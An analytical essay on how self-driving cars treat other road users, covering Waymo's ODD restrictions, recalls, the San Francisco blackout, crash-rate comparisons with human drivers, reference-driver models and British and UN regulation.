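If the car can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane. The definition mentions only crashes, so a car that stops across the exit of a fire station could arguably satisfy it.

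The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) was an early industry attempt to define how a car should stop in different circumstances. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition still needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that waits for remote help in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. A car's stops would then have to be acceptable to the people around it before its maker could call it fully capable within its ODD.

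### Shuttles, motorways and city streets

Different restrictions remove different people from the car's surroundings. The braking distances below assume firm braking of 6 metres per second squared and leave out reaction time.

| System | Example of its limits | Braking distance | People it still meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle | One site, in daylight, up to 25 mph | 10 m | Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers on the site |
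| Motorway-only system | Motorways in fair weather, up to 65 mph | 70 m | Merging drivers, road workers, emergency crews |
| City robotaxi | A mapped urban area, on a 30 mph street | 15 m | Almost everyone who uses a street |

Low speed makes mistakes less harmful, because a shuttle can detect a pedestrian late and still stop gently. However, shuttles often share space with people on foot, who use glances and small movements to settle who goes first. A shuttle's low speed can also be a nuisance on public roads. Where other drivers would do 30 mph, a shuttle travelling at 15 delays those stuck behind it by two minutes for every mile.

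Restricting a car to motorways removes oncoming traffic, crossings and most pedestrians. The remaining interactions happen fast, and a driver joining from a slip road needs a gap early. A system that keeps its lane well may therefore still fail to make room for joining drivers at a busy junction.

A city robotaxi's ODD restricts where and in what weather it drives much more than whom it encounters. Its developer can limit it to a few districts, but children, cyclists, delivery drivers and ambulances all use the streets there. Of the three, the robotaxi has the most to learn about considerate driving, and its ODD helps least with this.

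### The case for starting small

The best argument for restriction is that developers can test a small ODD much more thoroughly. Suppose they distinguish six types of road, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four densities of traffic. That makes 360 combinations, so 36,000 simulated tests allow only 100 for each. If the car drives only on two types of road, in two kinds of weather, in daylight and in two densities of traffic, there are only eight combinations, and the same number of tests allows 4,500 for each.

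Suppose a fault appears in one of every 500 tests of a particular combination. In 100 tests, the developers have about an 18% chance of seeing it at all, while in 4,500 they should see it about nine times. The fault could be a discourteous habit, such as stopping on a crossing in heavy traffic, as easily as a dangerous one. ISO therefore requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover. Developers should also test at and beyond the ODD's edges to check that the system switches off when it should.

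Limiting where a car drives also makes detailed maps practical. Waymo treats its maps as a kind of memory, so the car's computer can use more of its processing power on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A map can also show a crossing behind a parked van before any sensor detects it, so the car can slow down for someone who might step out. Axios notes that some rivals consider such maps unnecessary. Maps can also be wrong if the road has changed since the last update.

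A developer can then expand in steps. California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo for four programmes one at a time, in July 2019, February and November 2022, and August 2023. The company later added freeways in California and Arizona. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* treats this as a regulatory and social achievement as well as a technical one. In October 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026).

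A company can also tighten a car's restrictions after finding a fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, more than two weeks before Waymo filed the recall report. The changes made the cars less likely to encounter deep water, though no better at dealing with it. This was a sensible use of an operational design domain (ODD), since it mostly meant losing some trips in bad weather.

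### Driving almost everywhere with a person watching

Tesla, by contrast, lets customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in their own cars on most kinds of road, while the owner watches and remains legally responsible. Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* puts the number of subscriptions at 1.48 million in the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier. Tesla trains its software on data from these cars and hopes to end supervision once the software is good enough.

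The appeal of letting cars drive anywhere is that they encounter more varied situations. A fleet confined to a few cities never encounters a single-track lane with passing places, where one driver has to reverse for another, but over a million owners will eventually encounter nearly everything. If courtesy depends on local custom, a company with cars everywhere has far more customs to learn from. Tesla's supporters argue that software trained this way will learn to drive anywhere, and that Tesla will then quickly overtake Waymo because it won't have to prepare for each city separately.

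In an August 2026 post, Waymo called improving driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". It argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because driverless operation reveals situations that a human supervisor might "unconsciously smooth over". The post doesn't name Tesla, but in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Electrek interprets several of the post's lessons as a rebuke to the company.

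Waymo's argument is especially strong for manners. When a car hesitates at a merge, its owner may wave the other driver through or touch the accelerator without thinking of it as a correction. That removes the evidence that the car would have handled the merge badly. The software can learn from the intervention if Tesla records and studies it, but, as with any takeover, the recording doesn't show why the owner intervened.

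But Waymo's case is weaker evidence than the phrase suggests. Waymo also put employees behind the wheel while developing its system, so both companies have relied on supervision, and they differ over how widely to use it and when to stop. Driverless miles in a restricted area don't show how the cars would drive outside it. Waymo also has a commercial interest here, as it does when it criticizes end-to-end systems, and Axios notes that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

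Results so far favour Waymo. By August 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week, while Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 unsupervised miles after a year of its robotaxi programme, according to Electrek. Elon Musk has promised that unsupervised driving will be widespread by the end of 2026, a target he has moved repeatedly. Electrek sees no clear evidence that Tesla's software is about to work everywhere. Tesla's approach could still work later, since these figures only reflect who can run driverless cars at scale now.

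### Closed lanes on an open freeway

Freeways are simple roads, but Waymo's construction-zone recall is a good reason to doubt that they are socially simple too. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

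On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked off the lane next to theirs. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," one passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

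The company says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the fault that sent Waymos past stopped school buses, where a reasonable aim also overrode a more important one. The recall report mentions no collisions, but people may be working on foot in those zones, and they have to trust drivers to stay out.

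Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo's staff now identify planned closures more reliably, and remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered one.

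The recall report doesn't include Waymo's definition of the ODD, so it is unclear whether the roadworks lay outside it. In one of SAE International's examples, a freeway system is designed only for roads that are not under construction. In another, a car meets unannounced roadworks inside its ODD and asks for help. Waymo's cars were allowed on the freeway, where coming across a closure is an ordinary event. The danger to the people working behind the cones was the same whether the cars failed to notice that they were leaving the ODD or failed at something they were supposed to handle within it.

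The sequence also shows how narrow a fix can be. Waymo took its cars off freeways in April, improved their response to closures and let them back on. A month later, other cars entered construction zones in another state. Taking the cars off freeways protected road workers immediately both times, but it couldn't show whether the improvements were good enough, because a car that stays off freeways doesn't meet freeway roadworks.

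### Ambulances, fires and police tape

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. He noted that a human driver who obstructs emergency workers can be fined or even jailed.

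The letter doesn't name companies, count the incidents or explain their causes. A car that drives past a flare may not have detected it, which would be a perception fault. A car that blocks an ambulance may have detected it but had no plan for getting out of the way, which would be closer to a failure of consideration.

"Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'," Morrison wrote, though, and he called the inability to respond to them a functional insufficiency. That is surely right for a city robotaxi, which shares its streets with ambulances. No developer can exclude emergencies from an urban ODD without excluding the city. These events were foreseeable and inside the ODD, even if nobody could predict where the next one would be.

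NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem and arranged to hear their solutions by the end of July. Texas had already introduced rules that require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In June, Waymo had installed software for its construction-zone recall that improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

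### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Smith.

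Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. That precaution dated from the company's early days and had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road, which added to the congestion.

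This can happen quickly. Suppose ten assistants handle the city's requests and each request takes a minute, so they can answer ten a minute. They can keep up with eight requests a minute, but if fifteen arrive, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 150 cars after half an hour. The next car to request help will wait fifteen minutes, probably in a junction, where it may cause other cars to get stuck and need help too.

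Lost phone coverage may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile networks, while Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation. Smith also suggests that assistants could have reached the cars but the cars rejected their advice as unsafe. He presents both possibilities as speculation.

Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in batches. Afterwards it gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency workers.

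Waymo had designed its cars to handle a dark traffic light, so each one was inside the ODD, but the company had not prepared adequately for hundreds failing together. An ODD describes the conditions around one car, so it can easily miss a shortage of help that appears only when many cars need it at once. Such a shortage is foreseeable, as Smith points out, and an earthquake would make it much worse. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by LexisNexis, argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

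### Once in a million miles

Events like these seem rare to an individual driver. Suppose an awkward situation comes up once in every million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet it twice a week on average, with an 86% chance of meeting it at least once in any given week. Waymo says its cars deal with one-in-a-million events weekly.

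The expected number of times the fleet behaves badly is

B = m × r × q

where m is the number of miles, r is how often the situation occurs per mile, and q is the chance that a car mishandles it. If q is 10%, the fleet behaves badly about ten times a year. Restricting the ODD lowers r. If the developer avoids the roads where three-quarters of these situations happen, the number falls to between two and three a year.

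But q is still 10%. If the company expands from two million miles a week to eight million, it will be back to about ten failures a year. Better training or better rules can lower q, and the car keeps that improvement wherever it drives. Restriction lowers exposure without teaching the car anything, so its value depends on engineers using the extra time to do that teaching.

The same sum helps explain why careful companies find growth uncomfortable. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. More glitches don't by themselves mean worse driving, because both m and the variety of streets have grown. In the same period, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have.

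Tesla's cars have driven 380,000 miles unsupervised, so there is only about a one-in-three chance that they have met a situation that arises once in a million miles. If each of Tesla's subscribers drives 100 supervised miles a week, the fleet meets that situation about 148 times a week, although a person is there to deal with it.

Rare situations also arrive in clusters, which averages don't show. Five Waymos entered construction zones in Phoenix on a single day, and seven in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers differ in eyesight, habits and caution, so most of them will probably handle the same construction zone correctly, whereas cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake until somebody notices.

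### What it costs to stop

Stopping is the usual last resort for a car that is unsure, and it is often the considerate choice. If the car can't tell whether the shape beside a parked van is a child or a bin bag, it should stop, and the people behind can wait. But a stopped car takes up space that somebody else may need.

Let p be the chance that carrying on would hurt someone, H the harm if it did, and D the cost that stopping imposes on other people. Stopping is the better choice when

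p × H > D

Suppose an injury counts as 10,000 points, a minute's delay to one car counts as one point, and carrying on has a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone. The expected harm from carrying on is then 10 points. On a side street, stopping might delay five cars by a minute, which is 5 points, so the car should stop. At a busy junction in a power cut, stopping might delay 50 cars by a minute, which is 50 points, so the car should creep forward or get out of the junction before it waits.

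The points are invented, and a real developer shouldn't let delays to any number of impatient drivers outweigh a child's safety. But the example shows that D depends on where the car stops and how many others have already stopped. One stationary robotaxi is a nuisance, but hundreds could block roads when people need them most, in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car in its supposed minimal risk condition may even be the greatest danger on the street if it holds up an ambulance, because D may then include somebody's death.

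Most of this burden falls on people who never chose to ride in the car. Firefighters have to work round the stopped car, and police officers have to find out how to move it. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the development of these vehicles. A company that bears little of the burden of each stop has less reason to avoid one. Requiring it to report or pay for every lane its cars block would give it more reason.

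Developers can reduce the disruption from stopped cars without making the cars reckless. A car can pull over before it requests help, avoid stopping across a junction, and alert the cars behind so that they take another street. The company can keep enough assistants on duty for a bad day. A car that isn't sure whether someone is in its path should stop and stay stopped, but one that is only unsure whose turn it is at a dark traffic light can edge forward as a polite driver would, slowly enough to let anyone who objects go first.

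## How is a car's conduct towards other people measured, and how do today's cars compare with human drivers?

Most of the evidence on how self-driving cars treat other people comes from crash records, because companies have to report crashes but not close calls or discourteous driving. Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. It is harder to tell how often they block or frighten people without injuring them.

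### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares all their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone.

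Seven of the crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Nine injured a cyclist, compared with about 65 expected, a reduction of 86%. Chance matters with counts this small. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of seven runs from 2.8 to 14.4, so the true reduction for pedestrians is probably between 84% and 97%. The same calculation for cyclists gives 74% to 94%. Both ranges treat the human figure as exact, although it is also an estimate.

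The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists compared with human drivers. Waymo puts these reductions at 92% and 82%. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87–99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

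### Which human drivers?

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile, so it weights each district by how much its own cars drive there.

Waymo's cars also drive a lot late at night, when people crash more often. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore matched the hour and day as well, using 127 million driverless miles. People who drove in the same places at the same times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (77–88%) and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78–100%).

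People don't report all their crashes to the police, whereas self-driving car companies have to report even quite minor ones. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Its reductions in airbag and serious-injury crashes are at least as large, even though the human figures for those aren't corrected, so the correction can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

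The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% (60–75%) fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

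Only one of the 64 crashes in this study involved a pedestrian and only three involved a cyclist, which is too few to settle the question for either group. The intervals in the table's first row come from the calculation above.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | With pedestrians | With cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 93% fewer (84–97%) | 86% fewer (74–94%) |
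| Kusano and colleagues, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Any injury | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |

The cyclist figure in the last row is based on only three crashes, so although it looks alarming, it is compatible with anything from a much lower crash rate than human drivers' to one almost four times as high. Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the mileage, so they are better evidence about cyclist crashes if its human benchmark is sound.

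The choice of human benchmark makes a big difference in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, while the IIHS data give a reduction of 76%, so either percentage alone may seem more exact than it is.

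### Objections to the comparison

About half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty. The airbag figures support Waymo's reply. Empty seats also make little difference to whether a pedestrian gets hurt, so they hardly affect the figures that matter most for conduct towards others.

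The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car safe, but they think it is a useful baseline. Waymo says the comparison is meant to show its cars' effect on today's roads. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

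Even 271 million miles are too few for a precise estimate of deaths, because at the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over that distance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The main comparison also leaves out freeways, including the construction zones that Waymos drove into in 2026.

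Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the company probably couldn't have prevented most of them. However, the companies write these reports themselves. Jang had an AI model read such reports, and it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The same wording could easily mislead a human reader.

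### Tesla and the other operators

Waymo is the only American operator to publish enough mileage data for a comparison like this. The IIHS study found 50 crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that these companies' crash rates can't be known without their mileage.

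Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles are too few to show how its cars compare with human drivers. In Austin, where its robotaxi service began, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 29% chance of having none. Having no injury crashes over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's cars were better than people, and having one would be weak evidence that they were worse.

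Tesla also publishes the average distance between crashes for customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). That distance depends partly on the customers, who may take over in time to prevent a crash or pay less attention because the software usually works well. Such figures also tend to include motorway driving, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and to define a crash differently from Waymo's figures. Comparing them with Waymo's therefore can't show which company's software treats people better.

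Comparing crash rates can be misleading if they use different units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car was in a crash after 100. Official statistics often count crashes, while a company counts how many of its own vehicles were in one. Since an average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, comparing the two rates makes a company's cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

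Jang compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can't show who crashes more often, but it can include every operator. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front in about 12 fairly serious crashes for every 100 in which they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The comparison ends in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxis started, and Waymo's cars account for 79% of the driverless crashes, so it mostly describes Waymo.

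### What leaves no crash record

If a woman steps onto a crossing, sees that an approaching car isn't slowing and jumps back to the kerb, the car has failed to yield and has frightened her, but there is no crash to report. A car can also block a cycle lane, force its way into a queue or creep towards someone who is crossing slowly without spoiling its safety record. A company could even lower its crash rate by making its cars less considerate, for example by having them stop in the road whenever they were unsure and leaving everyone else to find a way round.

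Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a cyclist swerves round a stopped Waymo and a van hits her, the crash may appear in the company's reports to the government but not in its crash rate. This is a fair way to match the two sets of data, but neither then includes the harm a car can cause without contact.

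SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of accounts of such behaviour from government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a cycle lane. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) reports that robotaxis blocked junctions on 4 July 2026 as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show in San Francisco, and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours.

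The incidents CNN found were a tiny fraction of Waymo's millions of rides, as the company told CNN, but complaints are a poor guide to the total number of incidents. Three hundred complaints could represent 1,500 close calls if one person in five reports them, or 60,000 if one in 200 does. Complaints also can't show whether human drivers are any better, because hardly anyone writes to the city when an ordinary motorist fails to stop.

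Crash data contain a few indirect clues about conduct. In Jang's data, driverless cars were stationary in 65% of the crashes where two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The data don't show how many of these driverless cars had stopped sensibly and been hit by a careless driver, and how many had stopped where people had to squeeze past.

In metro Phoenix, the other driver fled after 43 of 88 police-reported crashes with Waymos, according to Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026). Experts suggested that sudden braking might cause some of these crashes, though Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to them. Some drivers may leave because the other car has no driver to face. If harsh braking were a serious problem, Waymos should be rear-ended unusually often, but Teoh and colleagues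 found that they were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers. The interval, from 65% less to 3% more, narrowly includes no difference.

### Measuring conduct directly

Traffic researchers measure near misses with quantities such as time to collision and post-encroachment time. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other, so a car 10 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car passes through a spot half a second after a pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is half a second, which most people would call a close call.

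These measures miss some inconsiderate driving. A car that creeps at 1 metre per second towards an old man three metres away has a time to collision of three seconds. That is longer than in the previous example, but he may well feel hurried. To detect this, researchers could record whether he speeds up or steps back, or ask him afterwards. For a merge, they could measure how hard the driver behind must brake, which is close to the courtesy cost that Sun and colleagues used in their simulations.

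The simplest measure is how often a car yields when it should. Goddard and colleagues counted the cars that passed before one stopped for a pedestrian. Repeating their experiment with robotaxis would allow a direct comparison with human drivers at the same crossing. Nobody appears to have published a yielding rate for driverless cars from such an experiment. Existing surveys mostly ask people how these cars ought to behave, and complaints come from people with a grievance.

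Companies could produce the figures more easily than anyone else. Campolettano and colleagues reported that Waymo's sensors have already measured how often other drivers speed. The sensors could also count how often those drivers, and Waymo's own cars, stop for someone waiting at a crossing. If a company's cars yielded 95% of the time on streets where people yielded 70% of the time, the company would have strong evidence of good conduct. But no general American rule requires companies to produce these figures, and an Arizona bill that would have made them report near misses failed to advance, according to SFist.

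Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that self-driving cars should be judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a viral video. He is right about crashes, for which good data exist. But for yielding and blocking, the public has mostly videos and complaints, and publishing better data would be the best way to make these less important.

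### Comparing a car with a model driver

Crash rates compare a fleet with everyone who drives, including drunk drivers. To compare a car with a good driver in a particular situation, engineers use a reference driver, which is a computer model of a competent human. They put the model and the car's software through the same simulated conflict and see which does better.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who is sober and already looking the right way, which people often aren't. It estimates when such a driver would notice something surprising and react. For example, if a car ahead starts to drift across the centre line, the driver's surprise grows as it becomes harder to believe that the other car will stay in its lane.

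In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts that someone else started, NIEON prevented ten collisions, made five less severe and failed to improve one. It cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software cut it by 93%. This is good evidence that the software responds well to other people's dangerous driving, although 16 cases is a small sample and Waymo built both NIEON and the software.

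Slowing down before anything happens is the most considerate thing a driver does, and a test of reactions can miss it. Suppose a child runs out near a school, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car hits the child at about 22 mph. With a reaction time of half a second, it hits the child at about 10 mph. A driver who had slowed to 20 mph on seeing the school, and took the full second to react, would stop more than four metres short of the child.

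In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports on the inquiry that followed. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model estimated an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison is evidence that the car reacted well, but it leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a school at that time of day.

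In June 2026 Waymo introduced a new model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), partly to cover this kind of anticipation. The research behind it is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), by Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprising and unwanted experiences. The model drives in a loop of four steps:

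1. It observes the other vehicle as a person would, by how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow. The apparent growth rate is roughly wv/d², where w is the vehicle's width, v the closing speed and d the distance. Halving the distance makes it four times as large, so the model, like a person, may not notice slow closing from far away.
2. It imagines many ways the other vehicle might move next. At first it favours those that follow the rules of the road, such as staying in lane, but it drops this assumption once the other driver breaks them.
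3. It adds up its surprise as events depart from what it wants and expects. When the total passes a threshold, it reconsiders its whole plan. A sudden swerve takes it there quickly, while a slow drift takes longer.
4. It then compares a limited number of new plans, including braking, swerving and doing both, and picks the one with the best expected outcome. It can't press or release a pedal instantly, and it needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot from one to the other.

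The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further changes, on a third, in which a car turned out of a side road without giving way. The model reproduced the main patterns in when people reacted and what they did. This is a fair test of whether the model generalises, but the other vehicle never responded to the driver, and none of the three situations involved a pedestrian or a cyclist.

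ReD is also a model of collision avoidance, which is only part of driving well. Its plans score better if they keep up the desired speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking, prevent or soften collisions and leave a safety margin, but not for saving somebody else time. A reference driver that scored plans this way would have no reason to let another car in at the roadworks unless closing the gap risked a crash. Waymo says the approach could extend to other interactions between road users. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try adding courtesy.

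### What the law requires

Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent human driver", which is also the standard in British law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised to drive itself in Great Britain only if it does so safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this and aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than beating the average driver. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

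A car could meet the test's safety standard without ever letting anyone merge. The requirement to drive legally may do more for courtesy, because under the Act a self-driving car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. That includes driving without reasonable consideration, so a car that persistently blocked others from merging might fail the test. But the Act requires only an acceptably low risk of infractions, and closing a single gap would be unlikely to count.

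Since 2021, United Nations Regulation 157 has covered cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Later amendments allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. These cars must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance uses a simple reference driver to help decide what is preventable. When another car cuts in, this driver is assumed to take 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. A collision that happens before the reference driver would have begun braking counts as unpreventable.

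Regulation 157 also limits how hard a car changing lanes may make an approaching driver brake. This is closer to a rule about courtesy than anything in the reference driver, because it restricts what the car can impose on others even when nobody crashes, but it doesn't require the car to make room for them.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving, including cars with no driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it that June. The draft also uses a competent and careful human driver as its safety standard. It relies heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the car is safe enough, and much therefore depends on which kinds of evidence the authorities require.

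In the United States, state traffic law mainly governs conduct on the road, and it was long written for cars with a driver to fine. California recently adopted rules that let police cite the companies that operate driverless cars, and Los Angeles officials are reportedly backing penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency workers, according to SFist. Such penalties would deal with some of the worst discourtesy, but only when an officer sees it or somebody records it.

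Britain could go further without a new law. The 2024 Act requires the government to monitor how authorised cars perform and to report on it every year. If the safety principles cover how often cars yield at crossings and how long they block other people, companies will have to measure both.

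## Can a car that behaves considerately be relied on to do so in new situations?

If a company did measure how often its cars yield at crossings and how long they block other people, and the results were excellent, the cars would have a good record. To say they would also behave well in a new situation is a separate claim about their disposition, and to say they act out of concern for people is a claim about their motive. In people, a good record, disposition and motive usually go together. Most people expect a neighbour who has been kind for years to be kind in an emergency. They assume that she cares about others and will still care when something new happens, which nobody can safely assume about a car.

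An imagined case helps separate the three claims. An elderly man has tripped and is lying in the lane of a residential street at dusk, unable to get up. An empty driverless car is approaching at 20 mph, and it was trained on no similar demonstrations. It has room to stop or steer round him. Hitting him would be a safety failure. Steering round him slowly would be safe, but would leave him in the path of the next car. A considerate driver would stop a few metres short with the hazard lights on to shield him, and call for help.

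The man needs a car with the right disposition, and its record is useful to him only as evidence of what it will do now. If it stops and calls an ambulance, he doesn't need it to care about him. Humane conduct therefore doesn't strictly require a motive, which fits Harris and colleagues' definition of prosocial driving. Motive could still matter indirectly if cars without any concern for people turned out to be less dependable in situations nobody had prepared them for.

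### What a clean record proves

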